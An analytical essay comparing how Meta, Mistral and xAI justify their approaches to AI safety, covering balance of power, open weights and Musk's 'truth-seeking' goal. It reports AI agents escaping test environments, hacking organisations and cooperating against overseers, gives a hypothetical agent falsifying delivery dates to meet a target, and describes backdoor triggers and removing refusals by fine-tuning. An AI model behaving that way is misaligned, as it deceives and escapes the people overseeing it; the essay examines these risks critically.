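Zuckerberg thinks the market will solve the technical problem of alignment. He argues that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so a company has to solve alignment before billions of people will adopt its agents. In a post on 15 September, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that this gives laboratories "a strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned. He infers that if billions of people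 are using and scrutinising these agents, the companies must have solved alignment to individuals, which he expects to be enough for a safe balance of power.

The incentive is real, but it works only on faults that users can see, such as an agent ordering the wrong groceries or refusing to write a letter. Users may never notice that an agent would behave differently if it had a chance to escape supervision, or that its plan in an unfamiliar field has a hidden flaw. Having a billion users adds little protection if none of them can understand what the agent is doing.

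Meta's own history shows that popularity is weak evidence of safety. In his Platformer column, Casey Newton recalls that Zuckerberg also presented Facebook as a way to empower ordinary people. Huge numbers of people adopted it, but four American states are now seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta over failures related to the dangers its platforms pose to children.

### Laboratories that keep their best models

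Zuckerberg accepts that releasing capable models carries risks, but he thinks it is most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In his view, a laboratory that does this, even for responsible reasons, is on the way to a single superintelligence that no other system can check. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. In September, he again criticised laboratories for holding models back, on a podcast covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

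OpenAI's problems that summer give him some support. One of its internal agents, which should have been in an isolated test environment, attacked Hugging Face. Keeping a model inside a company does not make it harmless, and outsiders can hardly prepare for a model they know nothing about. But OpenAI failed to contain the agent even on its own machines, with its own staff watching. If it had released the agent's weights, anyone could have run the agent with less supervision, and OpenAI could not have switched those copies off.

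Zuckerberg allows for some delay before release. He proposes that laboratories give the American government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. The government might also have "some period of advantage" with the most advanced systems. He accepts that a longer American lead could leave time to reduce new risks before a release, and Meta delayed its agent Muse for several months to make it safer. He disagrees with the more cautious laboratories mainly about how long to wait and who should decide, and he warns that even a month's delay could end America's lead.

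### Whether many AIs would check each other

Zuckerberg calls human control over AI "the ultimate question of balance of power". He accepts that AI could gain enough power to stop serving people, or at worst endanger humanity, so he does not share LeCun's confidence. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have different agents that pursue their users' goals and compete as companies do in an economy. He would also like several leading laboratories to build models with different values, so that the models can check each other.

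The number of agents matters less than how different they are. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of missing an attack by a rogue AI. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one attack in ten billion. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will miss one attack in ten. Bostrom had the same worry about developers who share code.

Billions of personal agents could easily run on a handful of models. Zuckerberg wants laboratories with different values, which would help, but he also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This helps smaller developers catch up, but it could also make their models more alike, including in their faults.

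Agents might also cooperate against the people in charge of them. OpenAI's agents did so through their message boards, but they all came from one company, so this does not show that agents from rival companies would. Companies compete, but they also form cartels when that pays better. Two agents with opposing tasks might both finish them more easily if nobody could switch them off. Zuckerberg does not explain what would keep them from cooperating to prevent a shutdown.

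Even agents that never cooperate could harm people by competing. A January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes a world in which some companies and governments keep control of their own AIs but cannot protect their people from uncontrolled ones, which cause pollution and war on an unprecedented scale. Its author thinks this could lead to extinction. These deaths would occur even though the world had avoided Zuckerberg's main fear, that a single AI would hold all the power.

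### The self-improvement example

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors, and each better version speeds up the next improvement. The journalist Alex Heath, writing in Sources, thought the most novel part of Zuckerberg's essay was its treatment of this process. Zuckerberg argues that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not give its system substantial compute for that purpose will fall behind. But he also sees a risk that a system that does improve itself could become the single superintelligence he wants to prevent.

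In his example, a self-improving AI finds ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. It could then have more effective compute than everyone else combined, even if it ran on only a fraction of the world's machines. Zuckerberg does not say how large the fraction would have to be, but it is easy to work out. Let *c* be the laboratory's share of the world's compute and *k* its gain in efficiency. Its machines now do *k* times as much as before, so they count as *ck*, while everyone else's still count as 1 − *c*. The laboratory's effective share is therefore

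*ck* / (*ck* + 1 − *c*).

| Laboratory's share of the world's compute | Effective share after a 10-fold gain | Effective share after a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

A laboratory that makes a *k*-fold gain ends up with more than half of the total if its starting share was greater than 1/(*k* + 1), which is just under 1% for a 100-fold gain. A single discovery of that size could therefore end a balance between a hundred equal laboratories.

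The formula assumes that nobody else benefits from the discovery. If every laboratory copied it, all would be 100 times as efficient and their shares would return to where they began. Zuckerberg writes that the industry copies innovations within months, but that may be too slow if the leading system makes further discoveries in the meantime, or if its owner keeps them secret.

Effective compute is not the same as power, either. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Lichtenberg reported that Wang thought the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. These obstacles could slow the leader and give others some time to catch up.

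Zuckerberg considers that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might keep each other in check. He does not want to rely on this, because he sees no clear reason to expect the systems to be benevolent. He argues instead that people must direct the significant majority of the world's intelligence towards their own goals. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies would build so much compute that they could use enough of it for self-improvement to stay competitive and still devote most of it to serving people.

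This answer equates a majority of compute with a majority of intelligence, but his own example shows why the two can differ. Suppose that the laboratories devote 80% of all compute to people and 20% to self-improvement. If the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient and the rest do not, people will direct 80% of the machines but only about 4% of the effective compute. For people to keep their majority, the laboratories would have to pass each improvement on quickly to the agents that serve people, or limit the self-improving systems to less than 1% of the world's compute.

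Zuckerberg's theory depends heavily on the majority, because he does not require self-improving systems to share human goals. He says a system that improves itself is by definition advancing its own goals. He thinks this need not be harmful, even if those goals are not fully aligned with many people's, as long as the balance of power favours people. If that balance fails, his only other protection is the laboratories' own watchfulness.

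### Who would enforce the split

Zuckerberg wants all laboratories to watch the objectives of self-improving systems carefully and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see signs of harmful behaviour. He does not say who would measure how each company uses its compute, and he proposes no penalty for using too much of it on self-improvement. Meta's board now reviews the company's model releases, but a self-improving system could become dangerous before anyone proposed to release it.

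The split would be hard to measure even with an inspector on site. When an engineer at Meta asks an agent to make Meta's training software faster, a person is directing an AI towards a goal, but the agent is also improving AI. A company could honestly count that work on either side. Competition would encourage it to choose the more convenient one, since Zuckerberg says that a lab that neglects self-improvement will fall behind.

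In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Musk expressed support, but Zuckerberg declined to join them. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies faced "significant liability" for harm. He also said that committing most compute to serving people was one of the best ways to develop AI safely.

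Liability can make a company careful about harm for which a court could later award damages. It gives much less protection against a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves no working court. It also cannot remove the pressure in Zuckerberg's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them limit self-improvement, but still spend more on it because it expects its rivals to do the same.

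A few companies already own so much compute that any one of them could upset the balance. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that five companies, including Meta, own two-thirds of the world's compute. That is about 13% each on average. Suppose one of them keeps its promise and devotes nine-tenths of its machines to customers. The remaining tenth is 1.3% of the world's compute, but after a 100-fold gain that nobody else shared, it would amount to about 57% of the world's effective compute. But this concentration would also make an enforced limit more practical, because five owners are much easier to inspect than five thousand.

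Wang seems more worried than Zuckerberg. He wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that Wang later pointed to Meta's growing investment in safety and to Zuckerberg's call to spend most compute on people. A limit on compute would be the kind of constraint Wang wants. But his second fear is about the system's capability, and people might fail to control such a superintelligence even if they directed most of the world's computers.

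### Newton, Aguirre and Meta's reply

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that concentrated power over AI is frightening. But he objects that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who has AI, when companies have yet to show that they can control it. He had just read about models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking people and organisations during routine tests, and could not see why anyone would conclude from this that companies should improve the models faster and give them to more people immediately. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had signed a statement asking the American government to develop a way to slow AI down.

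Newton also writes that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with a harm that people cannot learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does suggest some precautions, including tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. But he leaves the objection largely unanswered, because he says that society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples", and the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

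His complaint about self-interest is weaker as an argument against the theory. He points out that Zuckerberg's proposals for faster data-centre construction, looser rules on training data and legal protection for distillation would all help Meta. That is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it does not make them false. Anthropic and OpenAI could also gain commercially from limits on open models.

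Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He noted that AI models had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of the models was Meta's. Chan and Ortutay report that he wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development and to favour tools that people can control. His question applies to every laboratory, open or closed. Zuckerberg's answer is that no single AI should be strong enough to require such control, so the dispute depends on whether the balance of power would hold.

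Meta's best reply is that its critics also have to trust someone. A pause would need an authority able to inspect and stop every laboratory, including those in other countries, and that authority might abuse its power. If the pause covered only new models, the leading companies would keep the strongest existing ones. Zuckerberg can also argue that a company in a competitive market can sometimes put safety first, since Meta delayed Muse without waiting for its rivals.

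The reply shows that a pause has its own dangers, but it does not successfully defend the balance of power. Whoever enforces a limit on AI development need not have a superintelligence, just as nuclear inspectors do not need nuclear weapons. Zuckerberg's own safeguard would also require inspectors. Somebody outside the laboratories would have to see what their data centres were doing to know whether they were really using most of their compute to serve people, and would need the power to act if they broke that promise. A coordinated slowdown would require much the same powers.

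## Mistral: safety through inspection and decentralization

Like Meta, Mistral wants to keep a few companies from controlling AI, but its case is more practical. Zuckerberg wrote about superintelligent agents that would keep one another in check, while Mistral has talked mostly about customers and suppliers, such as a business that cannot examine the model it pays for, or a government that buys its AI from abroad. The company has argued that people can trust a model only if they can inspect it, that whoever builds an application should make it safe, and that depending on a few American firms is dangerous in itself. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does not take the risk of human extinction seriously, so he does not present Mistral's approach as protection against it.

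### The case for inspection

Mistral AI's founders made an early version of the argument in *mistral.ai strategic memo*, which they wrote for investors in 2023. They complained that OpenAI and its competitors kept their models secret and sold only the output. A business had to send its own and its users' data to a "black-box model" that it could not examine. The founders reasoned that nobody could guarantee that such a model's outputs were safe, so businesses could not use it in safety-critical applications.

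The founders also complained that when a developer keeps its training data secret, customers rely on a model whose sources they do not know. Developers can filter the output, but the founders called this "only a slim and breakable guarantee" that a model would not repeat sensitive material it had learned.

Mistral promised every customer access to the architecture and weights of its models, including models under a paid licence. It also planned models small enough for customers to run on their own machines, so that private data could stay there. The founders thought that being able to audit a model would matter particularly in health care and in technology with military uses.

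Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide which emergency patients to treat first. It could spend months testing a closed model, only for the owner to replace it the following week. If the hospital has the weights, it can use the same copy it tested. It can also hire any expert it likes to look for faults, whereas the owner of a closed model can limit what outsiders test.

But the hospital could inspect the weights without a public release. A developer can show them to a customer or a regulator under contract, and Mistral itself planned to keep its strongest models for "negotiated access". The argument from inspection therefore supports access for inspectors. To justify public release, Mistral also needs to show that outsiders will find faults that chosen inspectors would miss, and that finding them is worth the added risk of misuse.

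The founders also had commercial reasons for openness. They told investors it would set Mistral apart from OpenAI and help the company hire "highly coveted top researchers". OpenAI's founders had privately given a similar recruiting reason for their own openness.

### What the weights can show

Nobody can yet establish that a large model is safe by reading its weights. Engineers who certify flight software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but a model has no such lines. A single weight usually means nothing by itself, and any one ability may depend on millions of them.

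Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can find patterns of internal numbers that correspond to an idea, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's answer changes. In some models, they have also traced parts of the calculation behind a short answer. Researchers can use these methods to find a dangerous mechanism, but they cannot yet rule one out, because they have no complete account of what a large model might do in every situation.

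Inspectors therefore still rely heavily on testing, which has limits of its own. If the hospital asks a model 10,000 typical questions and gets no dangerous answer, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. But if the staff ask a million questions a year, a rate just below that limit could still mean nearly 300 dangerous answers.

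Ordinary tests are even less likely to find a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. A saboteur could train a model to misbehave only after a particular eight-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² possible phrases. The mechanism must be somewhere in the weights, so inspectors with access to them might find it without guessing the phrase, but a failed search would not prove that the model had no hidden fault.

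Access to a model's weights makes testing much more powerful. A tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and keep making them until the model stops refusing. A customer of a closed service usually has to find such prompts by trial and error. Testers can also fine-tune a copy to learn what it could do without its refusals, or build a monitor that tracks the model's internal computations while it runs. Criminals who download the model can also calculate such prompts and remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

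Mistral's founders were right that secrecy makes a model harder to check, but they overstated their case if they meant that access to the weights would provide the guarantee that closed models lack. Their objection to secret data also applies to any model whose developer publishes only the weights.

When Mistral released its first model, it made the broader claim on its website that open models would let public institutions and companies audit AI for flaws and "detect bad usage". 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* quoted the claim. Auditors can look for flaws in a downloaded model, but misuse is harder to detect when people run the model on their own machines.

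### A model as a programming language

Soon after Mistral released that first model, Mistral 7B, the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger published the model's answers to 178 prompts, many of them requests for harmful material. According to 404 Media, which also ran its own tests, the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide or for killing one's wife.

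The model refused to tell a tester how to beat his wife and suggested a therapist instead. It also argued against barring Jewish people from universities. But it gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. 404 Media reported examples rather than a failure rate, so the test showed what the model could produce but not how often it would do so.

Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety. He said the company had either not tested the model's safety or not published the results, and that it should have told people from the start if it meant to release an unmoderated model. Mistral then added a note to the release page saying that the version trained to follow instructions had no "moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. Mistral could not withdraw the model because it had distributed it as a torrent, which people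 download from one another's computers and which remains available as long as anyone shares it.

The episode supports part of the argument for inspection, since an outsider found the problem within days and without needing Mistral's permission. However, he found it by asking the model questions, as he could have done with a closed chatbot. His discovery led to a change in the model's description but didn't affect the copies people already had.

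Mensch defended the release a week later. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mistral 7B would explain how to make a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought it best to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. He compared such a model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware. He held that the maker of an application was responsible for distributing it safely, and that Mistral's duty was to give those developers tools for adding guardrails.

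Mensch developed the comparison that November, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), he pointed out that nobody regulates the C programming language just because criminals can write malware in it, and that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen their networks. He regarded language models as a more abstract way to program computers and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified treating them differently.

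There is a good case for this division of labour, because a crime novelist, a chemistry teacher and a children's charity need different limits, and the developer of a general model cannot foresee all of them. The charity knows who its users are and can test its chatbot on the questions they ask. It can also run a filter on its own servers, where users cannot remove it. Refusals trained into an open model are easier to remove, so a customer that relies on them may feel safer than it should.

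The comparison is weakest where the model supplies knowledge. A C compiler translates instructions a programmer has already written, so someone who wants to write malware in C must know how malware works. Mistral 7B could give bomb-making instructions to someone who knew nothing about explosives. Defenders of open models reply that such information is already on the internet. That was probably true of most of what Mistral 7B produced, though 404 Media noted that a Google search for ways to kill one's wife led first to a domestic violence hotline. The reply also becomes less convincing as models learn to solve problems whose answers nobody has put online.

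Mensch also wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". Aviation regulators do something close to that by certifying engines separately from aircraft. An engine can have faults that would be dangerous in any aircraft, and its manufacturer is the one who can prevent them. The same reasoning suggests dividing responsibility for AI according to who can prevent each kind of harm.

| Possible harm | Who can best prevent it |
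|---|---|
| A model has learned dangerous instructions from its training data | The developer, which chose the data |
| A shop's AI agent pays refunds to anyone who asks | The shop, which decided what the agent could do |
| A criminal downloads a model and builds a tool for fraud | The developer before release, and the police and potential victims afterwards |

Mensch's rule makes the maker of an application responsible for safety, which leaves a gap when the maker is a criminal. If someone downloads an open model and builds a fraud tool, the rule makes the fraudster responsible for its safety. The police can punish fraud afterwards, and banks can improve their defences. That may be enough for many crimes, but it is a poor way to handle harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic.

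In the memo to investors, Mistral's founders also called safety one of the company's "North stars". They promised to release models in stages, have a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for bad behaviour before release, and make sure people could use the models only for purposes that fitted Mistral's values. A developer cannot keep the last promise if anyone can download and change the model.

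Mistral also makes an application, the chatbot Le Chat, and is responsible for it under its own rule. In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Le Chat on ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. The Decoder reported that Le Chat repeated false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 60% when the question assumed the claim was true, and 80% when the tester asked for disinformation to post online. Ten claims are a small sample, but the result for leading questions is worrying because an honest user who has seen a false story might well ask about it that way.

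### Models that plan and act

The programming-language comparison has become harder to defend as companies have turned models into agents. A C program can surprise its author, but it takes only the steps that somebody wrote. When a shop tells an agent to reduce late deliveries, the agent chooses the steps itself. It might rewrite the delivery schedule or email suppliers, but it might also do something the shop may not have imagined, such as changing the dates in the database so that late parcels no longer count as late.

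Mensch has described this problem himself. He told CNBC on 29 September 2026 that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and called for systems to contain them (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, The Next Web, 2026). In a longer extract in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), he also said he thought companies needed "the right monitoring in place", and that Mistral supplied it to the businesses it worked with.

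The shop can limit the damage by deciding which databases the agent may change and by requiring a person to approve large payments. It cannot easily change the agent's tendency to take shortcuts, which comes from training. So the developer must share responsibility, even when the customer has good guardrails. This is more pressing with Mistral's newest large model. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that Mensch told France Inter in October that the model could work on tasks for hours and hours.

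Mensch also now describes models as more capable than he did in 2023. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reported that he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models could find weaknesses in software, suggest ways to exploit them and orchestrate attacks. He added that Mistral's own models could find the same weaknesses as Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

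### Independence from American suppliers

Mensch drew a different lesson from this testimony and warned the French army against letting Mythos scan its code, because the army would come to depend on an American supplier and could hardly reverse that choice. In 2023, Mistral's founders had already told investors that the lack of a serious European competitor was "a major geopolitical issue" given the strength and dangers of AI.

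This argument became much stronger in June 2026, when Europeans lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). *La dernière invention ?* (2026), a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reported that the American government had restricted the model and was discussing with Anthropic how to reopen access for trusted partners. Anthropic expected to restore the service within days, but a European hospital or ministry that relied on it would have learned that another country could cut it off, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

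The Next Web pointed out at the time that being hard to switch off does not make a model good, and Mensch conceded that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. A government may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that it could lose access to and a weaker one that it can keep. The weaker model may be good enough to run a hospital's appointment system, but it may not be good enough to defend a power grid against attackers who have the best AI.

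At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Mensch presented independence as a matter of international power. According to Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026), he warned that a few corporations were gaining too much control over AI and said countries must own and control their AI systems. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarised his aim as a stable balance of power. Zuckerberg uses similar language but wants the balance to come from billions of people with their own agents, whereas Mensch wants countries and groups of countries to have their own infrastructure.

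Decentralization of this kind could still leave each country with a single dominant supplier. The Decoder described Mistral as the only company in the European Union with competitive language models. If Europe's governments all moved to Mistral, they would replace one concentration of power with another. Open weights would give them some protection, but they would still need somebody to train the next model. Mistral also depends on foreign suppliers. In the memo, its founders planned to rent 1,536 H100 chips, which the American company Nvidia designs.

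Mistral has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mensch urged businesses to choose open source because closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them, and noted that this advice steered businesses towards Mistral. In October, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported Mensch's warning that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models. He gains if Europe agrees with him, but that does not change the fact that the June cut-off happened.

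Mensch also fears that the owners of popular chatbots could influence what people think. On 20 February 2026, in an interview with Le Monde and France Inter, he said that the real near-term risk of AI was its "massive influence on how people think and how they vote". He called assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok potential instruments of thought control. If 50 million voters used one assistant and it changed the vote of one in a hundred, half a million votes would change. Few users would notice a slight bias in its answers.

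More suppliers would make it harder for any one owner to do this. Open weights would also let researchers compare a fixed copy's political answers with those of later versions. But even an independent, French-owned model can mislead people if others manipulate the text it draws on. NewsGuard found that Le Chat confirmed a false story about the German politician Friedrich Merz and cited a fake news site registered only a day before it published the story. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that researchers at the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions each and judged all four Mistral models likely to use Russian propaganda.

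### Mensch on extinction risk

Mensch has rejected warnings about extinction for several years, though his reasons have changed somewhat. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that his competitors had a "very religious" fascination with AGI. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that he said talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he did not believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. He did expect AI to change people's jobs within about two years.

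The comparison with religion does little to answer whether a machine can do most of what people can do, because people can test a machine's abilities. Mensch's disbelief was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. By June 2026, according to CeSIA, AI models were getting near-perfect marks on almost every test that researchers had designed in 2023 and 2024.

By February 2026, Mensch was making the narrower claim that extreme risks from AI were "still science fiction" and that speeches warning of them were largely deliberate diversions by the people who controlled the tools of mass influence. He had been asked about warnings like those from Altman and Amodei. Altman had told the Delhi summit that "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, and had proposed an international body for AI like the one for atomic energy. A few weeks before the summit, Amodei had published an essay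 on the dangers of advanced AI, including biological weapons. Le Monde published Mensch's remarks under the headline "CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence are often 'distraction tactics'".

The word "still" leaves open what might happen later. He also treated several dangers as one. Loss of control to a superintelligence would require AI far beyond human ability, but a terrorist who wanted help with a virus would need only a model that knew enough biology, so doubts about AGI don't address that danger.

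On 8 June, Mensch met Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, for a public dialogue at Ifri, a French institute for international relations. In *AI and Systemic Risks*, Ifri asked them how countries could anticipate and reduce such risks, and listed vulnerable infrastructure and shifts in power between nations among its concerns. Hinton fears that AI may escape human control. If he is right, a French superintelligence could be as dangerous as an American one. Mensch is more concerned about who owns the systems, which matters much more if such an escape is still fiction, as he believes.

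Two days later, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch had accused American companies of "fear marketing". He thought OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that Mistral repeated the accusation in September, saying some companies were using the calls for a slowdown to strengthen their market position.

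His suspicion is reasonable, because an expensive safety rule does less harm to a rich company than to a small one. *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (Pajot, 2026), an October briefing for Ifri, also raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. But a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it. CeSIA accepted that AI companies gain from seeming close to AI that improves itself, yet noted that most scientists consider the scenario at least plausible and that independent tests confirm rapid progress. Hinton, a former Google employee, issues the same warnings though he has no chatbot to sell. Mensch also has commercial reasons to play down the risks, since strict rules would probably be harder on Mistral than on its larger rivals.

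### The charge of negligence

In the CNBC interview, Mensch said that the American debate over safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier that month, one of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website without permission. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet three times during tests and had broken into an organisation's real systems each time.

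Mensch can argue that these were ordinary engineering failures. If an airline skips maintenance and a plane crashes, people blame the airline and do not conclude that nobody can control aircraft. Likewise, a company that lets an agent out of a test environment should build a better test environment before it asks all its competitors to slow down. This criticism is fair whether or not AI could one day cause extinction.

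But the same incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. An agent that breaks into a website against its developer's wishes is out of control during the break-in, even if better precautions would have prevented it. Mensch accepts that agents do unexpected things, and he seems to assume that people will be able to notice and stop them. That becomes less certain as agents grow more capable, because a monitor has to recognise a harmful plan before the agent has carried it out. If the agent's work is too complicated for people to follow, they will have to rely on another AI to monitor it, and they will need a reason to trust that AI.

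Mistral had no plans to slow down, and Mensch expected its next generation of models to narrow the American lead "very significantly". If he is right, Mistral will soon have to contain agents about as capable as those that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can supply monitoring to the businesses it works with, but it cannot require strangers who download its weights to monitor their agents, whatever tools they give them.

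## xAI: safety through curiosity and truth-seeking

Elon Musk takes the danger of AI more seriously than Zuckerberg or Mensch does. He has warned for years that it could destroy humanity, and he signed the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. He also doubts that people will stay in charge of AI for long, whoever owns it, so his safety claim is about the goals an AI should have. He thinks a superintelligence that is curious about the universe and seeks the truth would probably let humanity live.

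Musk gives two independent reasons why a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safe, though he often combines them. He argues that a curious AI would keep people around because they are interesting, and that an AI trained to say false things may reason badly and become dangerous.

### Musk on the risk of extinction

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. In October 2024 he told a summit in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, with a chance of perhaps 10% to 20% "that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) reported that Musk wanted to be there to see how AI turned out, even if it turned out badly.

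In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded Musk of the 10% to 20% figure and asked whether he had changed his view. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he gave no new number but said the risk was not zero and he had decided to look on the bright side. Three years earlier he had said he would press pause, but he now said he sometimes thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

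Musk still talks about catastrophe. Senator Ted Cruz said in September that Musk had privately told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). That account is second-hand, and what Musk said in Riyadh could also cover outcomes less bad than extinction. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quoted him the same month as calling the danger "very significant at this point". On 1 December he told the magazine Tablet that there was a non-zero chance of a superintelligence getting out of control and killing all or nearly all of humanity, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

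Musk's support for a slowdown is weaker than it first appeared. In September, he reposted Amodei's essay calling for one and wrote that Amodei was right. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported this as support for the call. But Musk then explained that he agreed with Amodei about the risk and did not accept the whole plan, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

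Musk would rather have competitors test each other's models for a week or two before release, with the government stepping in only if a company ignores a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported that he wanted this to start immediately. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them. However, a review just before release might have come too late to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI models carried out during an internal test.

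In February 2026, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that it would be foolish to expect people to keep control of something a million times more intelligent than they are. He wanted to ensure that humans were at least "along for the ride". By July, he thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years.

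Many AI safety researchers count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, so the outcome Musk hopes for would be a disaster by their standard. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi credited Musk with admitting that people could not control a superintelligence, but noted that he still planned to build one. He also quoted Rob Bensinger's objection that people could instead push for an international ban on superintelligence.

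### From TruthGPT to Grok's "parents"

In April 2023, before xAI launched, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (Fortune, 2023). He expected that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would spare humans because they are an interesting part of it. According to Gizmodo, he also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" by making it politically correct.

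Shin quoted him as saying at the xAI launch that July that humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He later added beauty to truth and curiosity. In a statement that the quotation website Quotewise reproduces without a date, he said that truth would keep AI from going insane, curiosity would make it foster humanity, and a sense of beauty would make the future great. Of the three, it is hardest to see how a sense of beauty would protect people, since an AI might find the Earth more beautiful without cities.

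In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX employees that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). He said they would in effect be the AI's parents, because it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. According to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*, he presented this as a safety measure and called the staff some of the best humans on Earth. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reported that the company did not specify which internal messages and records it would use or how it would protect privacy.

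The plan fits badly with his 2023 objection to programming morality into an AI, which was that someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Training an AI to inherit the beliefs of SpaceX's staff means choosing theirs. It is also unclear how much of anyone's character an AI could pick up from engineering documents, which mostly record how to build rockets.

Later that month, Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) relayed this from a report in The Information and thought it made no sense, because if nobody can control the AI, it should not matter who builds it.

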